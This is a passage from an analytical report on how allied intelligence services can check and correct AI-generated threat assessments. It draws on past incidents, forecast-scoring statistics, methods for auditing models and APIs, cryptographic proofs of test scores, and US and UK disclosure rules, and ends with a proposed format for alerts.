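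The lack of an IFF reply was similarly weak evidence. If the equipment had failed on only 1% of sorties, 410 friendly flights would have given no reply, compared with nine enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board does not publish a failure rate, but it found that the encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly" and that many training exercises had already exposed the problem. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, also made the base-rate argument in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. He said almost any aircraft over Iraq was American or British, and asked why the Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all.

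The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but that would help only if they also had better information. The officers who rejected the American missile warnings could check the satellites and radars directly. The Patriot crew had to approve the decision to fire, but they had only a symbol and the lack of a reply to go on, one minute to decide, and no independent grounds for refusing.

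### The Vincennes: correct data about the wrong aircraft

People can also make mistakes when the sensor is right. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter, even though the ship carried Aegis, then the US Navy's most advanced air-defence system.

According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, radar on the nearby USS Sides showed Flight 655 climbing gradually. On the Vincennes, Captain Will Rogers asked for an update on the aircraft using its computer track number, 4474. He was told that track 4474 was descending at 450 knots. This was true, but the computer had by then reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet and given Flight 655 the number 4131. The airliner had been approaching at 360 knots.

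The radar data were therefore right, but the software had changed a label the captain was relying on. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper that uses data from the official investigation, examines how far the exchange of numbers could explain the crew's belief that the airliner was descending, and treats it as one possible explanation. Describing the disaster as a case of people ignoring a correct machine would understate the flaws in the system's design.

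The false report of a descent may not have decided the outcome either. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* that it came only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers fired, when Rogers already had permission. A crewman had also reported an identification signal used by military aircraft, but Crowe said the crew would have treated the aircraft as "unidentified, assumed hostile" even without this report. As in Kuwait 15 years later, people who expected an attack suspected an aircraft because they had no proof it was friendly.

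David Carlson, captain of the Sides, a second ship with its own radar, had correctly concluded that the aircraft was a civilian airliner, because it was climbing and giving off none of the electronic signals of an F-14. He did not tell the captain of the Vincennes, because he assumed that ship's more advanced system gave its crew a better picture than he had. Smaller allied services could make the same mistake if they assume that a larger partner's AI assessment already reflects their evidence.

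### Error rates in a hospital alert system

Military incidents are too rare for us to estimate error rates well, and the records mostly cover cases that went badly wrong. Hospitals produce many more alerts and later learn which patients were ill. One of the best-known tests was of software from Epic, a medical records company, that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The table gives the results per 1,000 stays.

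| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Only 12% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis, and the software missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. The alert had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, compared with 18 at the garrison. Sepsis was more than three times as common among all the patients monitored as launch preparations are at the garrison, but a sepsis alert was less than half as likely to be right as an alert at the garrison.

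The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Hospitals were already using the software widely when independent researchers published this test. Allies are even less likely to discover such a gap, since they usually cannot see the originator's test results, let alone repeat the test on their own data.

These figures describe an old version of Epic's sepsis model. In 2022 the medical news outlet STAT reported that Epic had revised the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it. Local training is useful because a model's error rates may not carry over from one hospital to another.

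### When people trust a machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence should raise doubts. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested for it by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

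This pattern is a concern for services that are introducing AI quickly, because a short training course could move staff from mild suspicion to excessive trust. The experiment did not test this, since it compared people with different backgrounds rather than following anyone through a course. The participants were members of the public, with no military training or responsibility for the result. Their answers depended on how difficult the task was and how competent they were told the adviser was. Service A's description of its model may therefore affect how far Service B's officers follow an alert, whatever the model's real error rates.

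The way language models explain their answers can also persuade people that the answers are more accurate than they are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' normal explanations, people overestimated the answers' accuracy, and their judgements separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internally calculated confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

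The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. This narrowed both gaps, so readers do respond to expressions of doubt. But the remedy depends on the model's confidence figures, which can be badly wrong on hard questions or unfamiliar data. It also fails if the next summary leaves out the expressions of doubt. At the garrison, a three-page explanation of why the vehicles look like launchers might persuade Service B that the alert is probably right, even though the alert would still have only a 27% chance of being real.

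Some intelligence professionals expect similar effects among analysts. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Debora Pfaff (2026) of the National Intelligence University warns that AI-written assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight or, under time pressure, accept them uncritically. Pfaff also thinks AI can influence a judgement before anyone drafts it, by affecting how analysts frame the problem and which explanations they consider.

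The essay argues its case without reporting an experiment on analysts or an estimate of how often they defer to AI. The results from Steyvers and colleagues make the concern about authoritative prose plausible, but their quiz participants had less reason to be careful than an analyst whose name is on a report. Edmondson's *Judgment Under Tempo*, another essay in the journal, argues that digital platforms that reward speed can gradually make analytic restraint harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely appears as an immediate error. If that is right, a service that waited for an obvious failure would not notice the problem.

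Pfaff recommends recording which parts of a product came from AI, keeping audit logs, using several models and training analysts to question the output. The evidence for training is mixed. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which Pfaff cites, found automation bias in experts as well as beginners and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. Using several models may also help less than it seems to, since different models often make the same mistakes. Audit logs are easier to defend, because they would let a service measure how often its analysts accept AI judgements that turn out to be wrong.

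### When false alarms make people stop listening

Too little trust can be just as harmful. A new duty officer at Service B has a 39% chance of seeing only false alarms in the first three garrison alerts, and a 21% chance of seeing only false alarms in the first five. An officer who concluded that the model was useless and began ignoring it would miss the 18 real warnings it gives in 1,000 days.

In June 1980, Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". After the November 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, had written that such errors were not rare and that he was disturbed by the "complacency" about them. False events continued after the repairs, the congressional auditors at GAO reported in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony given about four years after the false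 alarms.

SAC's crews responded to the second alarm in June 1980, as its procedures required for any indication of an attack. Afterwards SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should first compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors. This gave them something specific to check, so they acted more slowly without learning to disregard warnings.

In laboratory experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Participants lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. This suggests that labelling the alert as raised by a model could make Service B's officers too sceptical once they had seen a few errors, even if the label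 made them too trusting at first.

Field studies differ on how much harm false alarms do. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the rate raised expected deaths from a tornado by 12% to 29%. Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, found that about 45% of the alerts warning controllers of possible mid-air collisions were false. But controllers in centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to real ones, and they often redirected the aircraft before the alert sounded.

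The difference may arise because the controllers could see the aircraft on their own radar screens and judge each alert for themselves, while most households have only the tornado warning. Service B has no images of the garrison, so its duty officers are in a position more like that of the households.

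## What a partner can check without seeing the data or the model

Service B can test Service A's figures without seeing any images of the garrison. The simplest check uses only Service B's own files. Stronger checks require Service A to run its model on cases Service B chooses, and the strongest also require Service A to attach a cryptographic proof to the result.

### Keeping score of past alerts

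When an alert arrives, an officer at Service B can record the stated probability, the event it refers to and the date by which the outcome should be known, then add the outcome later. Service A doesn't have to reveal anything beyond the reports it already sends. Since few services score their own forecasts, Service B's log may be the only record of how the forecasts turned out.

The main difficulty is the number of alerts this takes. If decoys are out on 5% of quiet days, an alert that Service A rates at 27% is real only 17% of the time. Service B might want an 80% chance of noticing the error and accept a 5% risk of finding fault with a figure that is in fact right. The number of resolved alerts it needs is then

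n = [(1.96 × √(0.27 × 0.73) + 0.84 × √(0.17 × 0.83)) / (0.27 − 0.17)]² ≈ 140

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. About 38 of 140 alerts should be real if Service A's 27% is right, and about 24 if the true rate is 17%. Finding 27 or fewer real alerts would be good evidence that 27% is too high.

With the decoys removed, the model raises about 40 alerts a year, so the test takes roughly three and a half years. After one year, it would have only about a 30% chance of exposing the error. The test exposes large errors much sooner. If Service A had claimed 50%, fewer than 20 alerts would be enough, which would take about half a year.

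When Service A sends words instead of numbers, Service B can ask several readers what probability they think each phrase means. *Analysis reports vs. prediction market* (2018) describes this method. The resulting score depends on the readers' interpretation as well as on Service A's accuracy.

A service can also make its record look better than it is by sending many easy assessments, such as reports of quiet days, so Service B should score the alerts separately.

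### Alerts that never resolve

The 140 alerts must all have known outcomes. If a fifth of all alerts never resolve, roughly the share of Canadian forecasts with unclear outcomes, Service B needs 175 alerts, which would take nearly four and a half years to collect. To check whether the unclear cases had distorted their result, Mandel and Barnes counted them as partly true, at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The average Brier score rose only from 0.074 to 0.090.

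Unclear cases could distort the check more at the garrison, because false alerts may be resolved less often than real ones. Launchers driving out of the gate confirm a real alert, but there may be no clear event that shows an alert was false. If Service B learns the outcome of every real alert but only half of the false ones, it will count 18 real alerts among about 64 resolved ones in 1,000 days. That is 28%, which seems to confirm Service A's 27%, although the true figure is 17%.

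Service B may also have to get the outcomes from Service A, because only Service A has the images. If the decoys fooled Service A's analysts as well as its model, the analysts would record each decoy as a real preparation. The log would then have 57% of alerts marked as real, and Service B would conclude that Service A was too cautious.

The predicted event can also change between reports. An alert about launchers "preparing to move" may later become "increased activity", which almost any truck movement would satisfy. Service B can guard against this by scoring the wording it first received and treating any revision as a new forecast.

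### Correcting a partner's figures

Once the log is long enough, Service B can use it to draw a correction curve, which shows how often Service A's claims at each stated probability have turned out to be true. Service B can then adjust Service A's figures instead of only accepting or rejecting them. It does not need to know how Service A produces its figures, as long as it knows the method has not changed.

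With few data, it helps to assume a shape for the curve. Mandel and Barnes used this one to correct the Canadian analysts' underconfidence:

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

Here f is the stated probability and t is the corrected one. Any value of a above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, and a value of 2.2 worked best for those analysts.

A curve of this shape would mislead Service B about the garrison. It turns 27% into 17% when a is about 1.6, but it then also raises a crisis estimate from 67% to 75%. That estimate should fall, because decoys make every alert weaker evidence. The right correction divides the odds by 1.85, the factor by which the decoys increase the false-alert rate. This turns 27% into 17% and 67% into 52%. Service B could choose between the two curves only if it had logged alerts at more than one base rate or already suspected decoys.

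### When the model changes without notice

If Service A discovers the decoys, updates its software and starts reporting an accurate 17%, but nobody tells Service B, then Service B will keep dividing the odds by 1.85. It will read the new figure as about 10%, so the correction will now introduce an error.

Weather services know this problem well because they routinely correct their forecasting models' output against past observations. Between 2010 and 2023, three updates to the German weather service's model drastically changed its systematic errors, according to *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024), so corrections learned on earlier versions might no longer help. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues, 2020) describes two remedies. A service can learn its corrections from recent forecasts only, but the corrections often get worse for a while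 after an update. Running the new model on old cases, which weather services call reforecasting, works better but takes a great deal of computing.

Reforecasting would suit allies because it doesn't require them to share images. Service A could run each new version of its model on its archive of garrison images and send Service B only the dates and the new probabilities. Service B could then rebuild its correction curve in days. Rebuilding the curve from recent cases would work badly, since one season brings only about ten alerts.

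If Service A rents a language model from a company, even Service A may not know when the model changes. Customers tend to assume that a numbered version stays the same, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that they have had no practical way to check. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap way to do so. The method looks for prompts where two possible next words are almost equally likely, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model tends to upset this balance, so that one of the two words stops appearing.

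One study monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matched a public notice that the provider had redirected requests to a different model. Checking a service every hour would cost about 52 cents a year. A provider that sends only some requests to a substitute model is harder to catch. To detect this, *API-TAIL* (2026) searches for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to give.

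Service B could run such tests only if Service A let it send prompts to the model, which few services are likely to allow. But Service B can reasonably ask whether Service A runs them on its suppliers' models.

### Test cases from the receiving service

Service B can test the model with a challenge set, a collection of inputs whose true answers it already knows, instead of waiting for the adversary to provide cases. For the garrison model, the set might contain satellite images of empty yards, convincing dummies and Service B's own launchers.

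Testing a model on five decoy images can show in an afternoon whether decoys fool it, which would take years to learn from a track record. A model that flagged decoys no more often than other quiet scenes would have about a 1 in 860 chance of raising three or more alerts on the five images. A model that decoys fool 90% of the time would raise three or more alerts on 99% of such tests. The images should show different decoys in different settings, because five pictures of the same decoy amount to little more than one test.

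Service B would learn whether decoys fool the model, but not how often the garrison's commander puts them out, and the 17% depends on both. It would also learn which tricks work, which Service A wants to keep from leaking. Service A might therefore agree to return only totals, such as "four of five decoys raised an alert". Service B takes a risk too, because its forged cases reveal which deceptions it knows about.

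Service A could cheat by treating the test differently from ordinary work. It could have its best analysts look at the images, or keep the images to train its next model. Commercial providers can also treat tests differently, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that avoids recognisable patterns. A provider that detects a test may send the questions to another model, or mix that model's answers with its own. Service B should likewise use each case only once and hide it among routine material. Hiding cases is easier with text, which Service B may already send in quantity, than with images from Service A's own satellites.

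### Exercises and outside testers

A joint exercise avoids the problem with the images. Service B moves real launchers and dummies around one of its own bases on dates it keeps secret, while Service A watches by satellite and sends alerts through the usual channel. This tests every step, including the wording of the alerts and whether a caveat reaches the duty officer. However, Service A reveals something about how often its satellites pass and how quickly it reports.

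Exercises have drawbacks as well. Service B's launchers may not look like the adversary's, and Service A will probably know roughly when the exercise will happen and assign good people to it. Each launcher movement is expensive, so there will be few test cases. The messages must also be impossible to mistake for real ones, because a simulated attack set off the American false alarm of November 1979.

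Allies could also have a laboratory that both trust run the test. Service A hands over the model, Service B hands over the test cases, and the laboratory returns a score. The services keep their secrets from each other but have to show them to the laboratory, and a leak there would harm both. Service B also has to trust that the model in the laboratory is the one Service A uses to monitor the garrison.

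Byman recommends that the United States share more in low-risk areas, such as climate security, to develop procedures and trust for riskier cooperation. Allies could test models in the same order, starting with one that predicts floods.

### Proof of a test score

Cryptography can replace some of the trust in the laboratory. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, apply the idea to a language model's test score, in steps that two allied services could follow:

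1. The services agree on how to score the test.
2. Service A publishes a commitment, a code computed from the model that reveals nothing about it but no longer matches if anyone changes the model.
3. Service B chooses the test cases and sends them to Service A.
4. Service A runs the model and returns the score with a proof.
5. Service B's computer checks the proof against the commitment in under half a second.

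The order matters because a provider that knows the test cases in advance can prepare for them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model could be certified as more than 99% accurate on a known test set but be right less than 30% of the time on fresh data of the same kind.

Proofs still require a lot of extra computing. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 1,000 times or more the work of running the model. The paper proposes spot checks instead, in which the owner commits to all the model's intermediate calculations and then opens a few at random. This catches a substantially different model but not every kind of cheating, and it exposes some of the model's internal values, which Service A might not accept. *NanoZK* (2026) keeps the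 proof for each part of a layer under 4 kilobytes, so that its size reveals nothing about the model's design. *FairZK* (2025) instead proves whether a model is fair, without running it on test cases.

The other approach relies on hardware. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the model's owner and the auditor each send encrypted material to a sealed area of a computer that neither can look into. The chip runs the test and signs the result. It can also sign later answers to show that they came from the tested model.

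The table compares costs. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training.

| Method | Model size | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds per text of 512 tokens |
| Proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 131 seconds per text of 512 tokens |
| Proof of fairness (*FairZK*) | 47 million | 343 seconds |
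| Spot checks (Anchuri and colleagues) | 7 billion | Milliseconds per answer |
| Sealed hardware (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor |

At 131 seconds each, 250 short texts would take about nine hours, which is acceptable for a test that allies run once per model version. Liang and colleagues added up timings for separate parts of the calculation, measured on artificial data, so a complete run may take longer. The leading commercial models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters. A garrison image detector could be far smaller, so proofs may become practical for it first.

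Sealed hardware should become cheaper too. Schnabl and colleagues used ordinary processors and expect that suitable graphics processors could cut the extra cost to about five times. But everyone involved has to trust the chip's maker. If that company is based in Service A's country, Service B may feel it has only moved its trust from one institution to another.

Both methods also tested an altered copy of the model. The proofs use a version with rounded numbers, and the sealed hardware had room only for a compressed version. The compressed version answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model. If Service A uses the full model at the garrison, the certified score is for a slightly different model.

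### A certified model can still be fooled this morning

Even a perfect proof covers only the test set. It could show that Service A's model caught 90% of the preparations in 1,000 test images and raised false alerts on 5% of the quiet scenes, but it could not show that this morning's image resembles those 1,000, that the vehicles in it are real, or that launchers still prepare on 2% of days. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee that a model is safe or fit for a particular use.

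Service A could go further and prove that the certified model produced today's alert from today's image. That would rule out an unannounced model update or a figure altered in transit, and Service B's correction curve would remain valid as long as the commitment stayed the same. But an alert triggered by a decoy would still pass this check, because the proof starts from the image and the decoy is already in it.

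### When an ally has a reason to shade its figures

An ally may also misstate its confidence deliberately. Byman found that some allies fear the United States will use intelligence to manipulate their decisions. Exaggerating a threat can win support, and hedging can protect the author from blame.

It is hard to tell exaggeration from honest error, even afterwards. In December 2003 Shlomo Brom, a former senior Israeli military intelligence official, called his country's spy agencies a "full partner" in the flawed assessments of Iraq's weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-General Says Israel Inflated Iraqi Threat*. A summary of his article by the Carnegie Endowment (2003), an American think tank, lists a tendency to assume the worst case as one cause of the flaws. In The Forward's *Israeli Intelligence Probe Asks What Did We Know*, Scott Ritter, a former United Nations weapons inspector,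 made the much more serious allegation, still unproven, that Israel had deliberately overstated the threat to encourage a war. An ally reading the assessments in 2002 could not have told from the wording which explanation was right.

Some allies have a reason to understate a threat. *National Responses to Transnational Terrorism* (Jensen 2012) models two countries facing the same terrorists, who attack whichever country is less well defended. Each country therefore wants the other to feel safe and spend little on defence. If neither can verify the other's reports, both are tempted to play down the threat, and full sharing is impossible. If they can verify them, a country with reassuring intelligence will prove it. A country with slightly less reassuring intelligence must then prove its own, or the other will assume it is more alarming than it is, and so on until everyone has disclosed everything.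 But real services have legitimate reasons to keep their evidence secret, so a partner can infer less from an ally's refusal to prove a figure than it could in the model.

Even under a proper scoring rule, a political stake can outweigh the score. Suppose Service B will send reinforcements if the stated probability is at least 40%, and Service A's government wants them. Service A believes 27%. Stating 40% worsens its expected Brier score by (0.40 − 0.27)², or about 0.017. In general, overstating p as q pays if

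V > K × (q − p)²

where V is what the reinforcements are worth to Service A and K is what a full point of Brier score is worth to it. To keep Service A honest here, K would have to be about 59 times V. The penalty grows with the square of the lie, so scoring discourages a claim of 90%, which costs 0.40, much better than it discourages a nudge across a threshold. If Service A believed 38%, stating 40% would cost it only 0.0004.

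*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a weather forecaster advising a mayor who will hire a banquet hall if rain is likely. The forecaster's relative owns the hall, so the forecaster gains by exaggerating the chance of rain. The mayor can restore honesty by adjusting the forecaster's pay to cancel that gain, but only if she knows how large it is. If she knows it only roughly, she can limit the exaggeration, especially by punishing errors more heavily near the probability at which she would change her plans, but she can't eliminate it. A rough equivalent among allies would be to ask Service A's government to pay for part of the reinforcements.

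A forecaster with no stake in the decision may still misreport a probability. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) considers people who dislike risk. For example, an analyst might receive a bonus of 100 points minus 100 times the squared error. Honestly reporting a 27% chance that the launchers will move earns about 93 points if they stay and 47 if they move, for an expected score of about 80. Reporting 50% guarantees 75, which an analyst who dislikes risk may prefer.

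Delay has a similar effect. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) examines forecasters who are scored only once the outcome is known and who value later rewards less. A one-year forecast of an attack can be scored as soon as an attack happens, but otherwise only at the end of the year, when the analyst may have moved to another post. If she gives that later score half the weight of an early one, the probability that it is best for her to report rises from 27% to 43%.

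Reputation is a stronger restraint when two services expect to deal with each other for decades. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) shows why accuracy benefits someone whose partner is unsure of their motives, and that they can sometimes gain by exploiting the credibility this earns. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) finds that if the potential conflict of interest is large, the stakes should start low and rise, which supports Byman's advice to begin with low-risk subjects. But a partner could report honestly on floods for years and then exaggerate one missile alert in a crisis, and a single alert would barely affect its record.

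A signature from sealed hardware would make that harder, because Service B would receive the model's 27% and could compare it with what Service A's analysts wrote. Service A would still decide which alerts to pass on. If it agreed to send a signed result every day, including days without alerts, Service B would at least notice when one was missing.

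## What a machine-made assessment should state when it is shared

Most of Service B's checks depend on something Service A chooses to state, such as a probability, a date or the fact that a model raised the alert. American agencies already have to state some of this, and British researchers have examined what senior officials want to know before they act on AI findings. Both the American requirements and the British research focus on readers inside one government, so a format for allies has to include more.

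### The American duty to disclose AI

In January 2025 Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, signed ICD 505, a directive on AI, and ODNI published it with minor amendments as *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The directive requires an agency to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when the agency's AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data it sends. The agency need not do so if operational needs, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it.

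This exception matters most for foreign partners. Agencies routinely remove sources and methods from what they release abroad, and a detection model is a method, so the exception will often apply. An American analyst with an unmarked report has other ways to learn about the model. The directive sets up a central registry of AI models that other US agencies can search, with some exemptions, but it does not provide for allies to use it. Agencies must also give their chief AI officer at least 30 days' notice of planned model changes that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. They have no duty to notify a foreign service whose corrections depend on the old model.

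The directive also does not require agencies to tell recipients when they have used the exception. An unmarked report may be the work of people alone or of a model whose role is secret. Marking only the secret cases "AI use withheld" would reveal that AI was used. An agency could instead put those words on whole categories of reports, whether or not AI contributed to each one. Partners would then know not to assume a human author, though they still could not tell which reports came from a model.

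Two technical provisions also affect allies. The duty to inform does not apply when an analyst lawfully uses a free public chatbot that no agency has modified. And if a model could reveal classified data it has processed, its output must normally carry the most restrictive markings found on any of that data. A single document that may not be shared abroad could therefore prevent every alert from that model from being shared abroad, although staff can choose other markings where classification guidance supports them.

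### Whether the directive still stands

ICD 505 builds on NSM-25, President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum does not name ICD 505 or mention telling recipients about AI.

The directive probably survived, at least at first. Its authority comes from legislation and an older executive order, and the duty to inform recipients does not depend on NSM-25. A federal statute, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, separately requires the director to maintain AI policies for the agencies. The risk-management rules in ICD 505 have a weaker basis, because their minimum requirements come from NSM-25 and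 the framework published with it.

In July 2026, ODNI still listed ICD 505 among its directives. FAS, an American research group that marks rescinded directives on its own list, had not marked ICD 505 as rescinded. These lists are weak evidence that the directive was still in force, because the intelligence agencies' *AI Ethics* page also still listed the framework that accompanied NSM-25.

NSPM-11 called for a new governance policy by 3 September, and agencies then had to bring their own rules into line with it. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) had reported in March that ODNI was already working on new standards. A partner that relies on the duty to inform should therefore ask whether that duty is still in force, and in what form.

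The new memorandum required officials to submit standard methods for testing national security AI by 3 October. If Washington shared these methods, allies could have a common way to describe a model's performance. The memorandum also requires safeguards against companies materially changing an AI system without the government's knowledge, which could help agencies warn their partners when a model has changed.

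### Citing a model as a source

An American standard, ICS 206-01, gives more detail about what a reader needs. ODNI signed it on 2 December 2024 to replace an unpublished 2017 version, Federal News Network reported. It covers public and commercial information, including when analysts combine that information with secret sources. The standard would cover the garrison alert if Service A were an American agency using commercial satellite images, but probably not if the images came from a secret satellite.

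According to the website Pangea Research, the standard treats an AI tool as a source whose reliability the reader must be able to judge. For an image model, this means documenting its training data, its accuracy and the threshold at which it reports a detection. A checklist in Zubic's *ICS 206–01* adds the tool's name, version and settings, and performance measures such as precision and recall.

Precision is the share of alerts that are real, and recall is the share of real events that the model catches. At the garrison, precision is 27% and recall is 90%. But if Service A tested the same model on a set in which half the images showed real preparations, precision would be 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05), or 95%. Citing "precision 95%, recall 90%" without stating the share of real preparations in the test set would be accurate but badly misleading.

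*Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post by Mason for a software company, gives a sample citation for text-generating models that names the platform and quotes the prompt. The citation omits the model's version and error rate, so a reader could repeat the question without knowing how much to trust the answer.

The standard's rules on origin are more useful to allies. Pangea Research explains that when a data company repackages someone else's material, the citation should identify the original owner or creator, where the data are hosted and what has changed. The same information about a relayed alert would help Service B avoid double counting. Because the standard is unclassified, allies can adopt parts of it without asking for access.

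### What British officials wanted to know

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examined how British analysts should present findings from AI to ministers and senior officials. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials considered a fictional threat to an election, using invented output from a machine-learning classifier.

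The officials questioned the AI's findings much harder than they normally question intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to explain its cause. They would let its findings prompt an investigation, but would not take high-stakes action on those findings alone. They wanted corroboration from sources that did not use AI and whose reasoning people could follow. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching.

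Asking for a source that doesn't use AI is a reasonable rule of thumb, but such a source is not always independent of the model. A human analyst who examines the same satellite image would satisfy the rule, yet the same decoy may fool both the analyst and the model. The rule would also exclude a second model that monitors radio traffic, even though the garrison's commander would need a separate trick to fool it.

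Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered format, with a main text that everyone can read and technical detail available on request, perhaps in an annex. Officials could also get a short expert briefing just before an important decision. One level of detail does not suit everyone. In the exercise, officials who understood the technology led the discussion and left others out of parts of it. One participant, who said "I know so little about AI", did not feel confident enough to decide.

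Most participants thought that a finished report usually needs to state only that AI contributed, because the analyst has already allowed for the model's errors. Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts summarize a model's test results as its accuracy and past consistency, then combine the two into one confidence rating. A single rating may suit a minister who can question the analyst in person, but it would leave out the figures an ally needs to update the assessment. An ally also couldn't tell from the garrison model's high accuracy how many of its alerts are false. The study left intelligence shared by foreign allies to future research.

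It also proposed an accreditation programme to check that AI systems meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and that their known biases are recorded. Each organisation would separately test whether a system suited a particular problem. Accreditation could help allies because Service A could report that its model had passed without revealing how it works. But Service B could not tell from the pass how strong any given alert was.

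The UK government's guidance on uncertainty, published 11 months after the study, does not mention AI, though analysts may have internal guidance that does. In June 2026, *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* argued that many analysts still could not judge what AI tools were doing or which tasks the tools suited. The essay draws on earlier publications rather than a new survey, so it is weak evidence of how much training analysts have had.

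### A format for the garrison alert

The format below combines parts of these rules with remedies for the errors described so far. It is not an adopted standard. The entries assume that Service A has tested its model on ten past moves and 100 quiet days.

| Field | Entry for the garrison alert | Distortion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and range | 27% (13% to 47%) that launchers are preparing to move today | Vague words and false precision |
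| Base rate used | 2% of days | Disagreement caused by a hidden starting estimate |
| Likelihood ratio | 18 | Mistaking the detection rate for the chance that an alert is real |
| Chance of deception | Not included. If decoys are out on 5% of quiet days, the ratio is 9.7 and the probability 17% | Trusting a model that decoys have fooled |
| Test conditions | Clear summer images; no test in snow | Using summer error rates in winter |
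| Missing inputs | All images received; no radio intercepts yet | Mistaking a partial check for a full one |
| Lineage record | Source K7, model M3 | Counting a copy as confirmation |
| Machine's role | Model raised the alert; no analyst has checked the image | Judging a model by human analysts' record |
| Expiry time | 06:00 tomorrow | Acting on an old alert |
| Duty to forward caveats | Pass on all fields and any later correction | Losing doubts at handoffs |

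Any two of the probability, base rate and likelihood ratio determine the third, so a reader can check whether all three are consistent. If an editor rounds 27% up to one in three, they no longer are, because a 2% base rate would need a likelihood ratio of 24.5 to produce that probability. Service C could then tell that someone had altered the report, even if it didn't know Service A existed.

If Service A has an estimate of how often the commander displays decoys, it should factor that estimate into the main probability. If it has none, it should state that the main probability assumes no decoys and calculate a second figure that allows for them. Service B may know more about the commander's habits and can choose between the two figures. If nobody has considered deception, the entry should read "not assessed", because a reader could take a blank to mean that Service A had looked for decoys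 and found none.

Test conditions should include the test date. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of machine-learning models got worse over time as new data drifted away from their training data.

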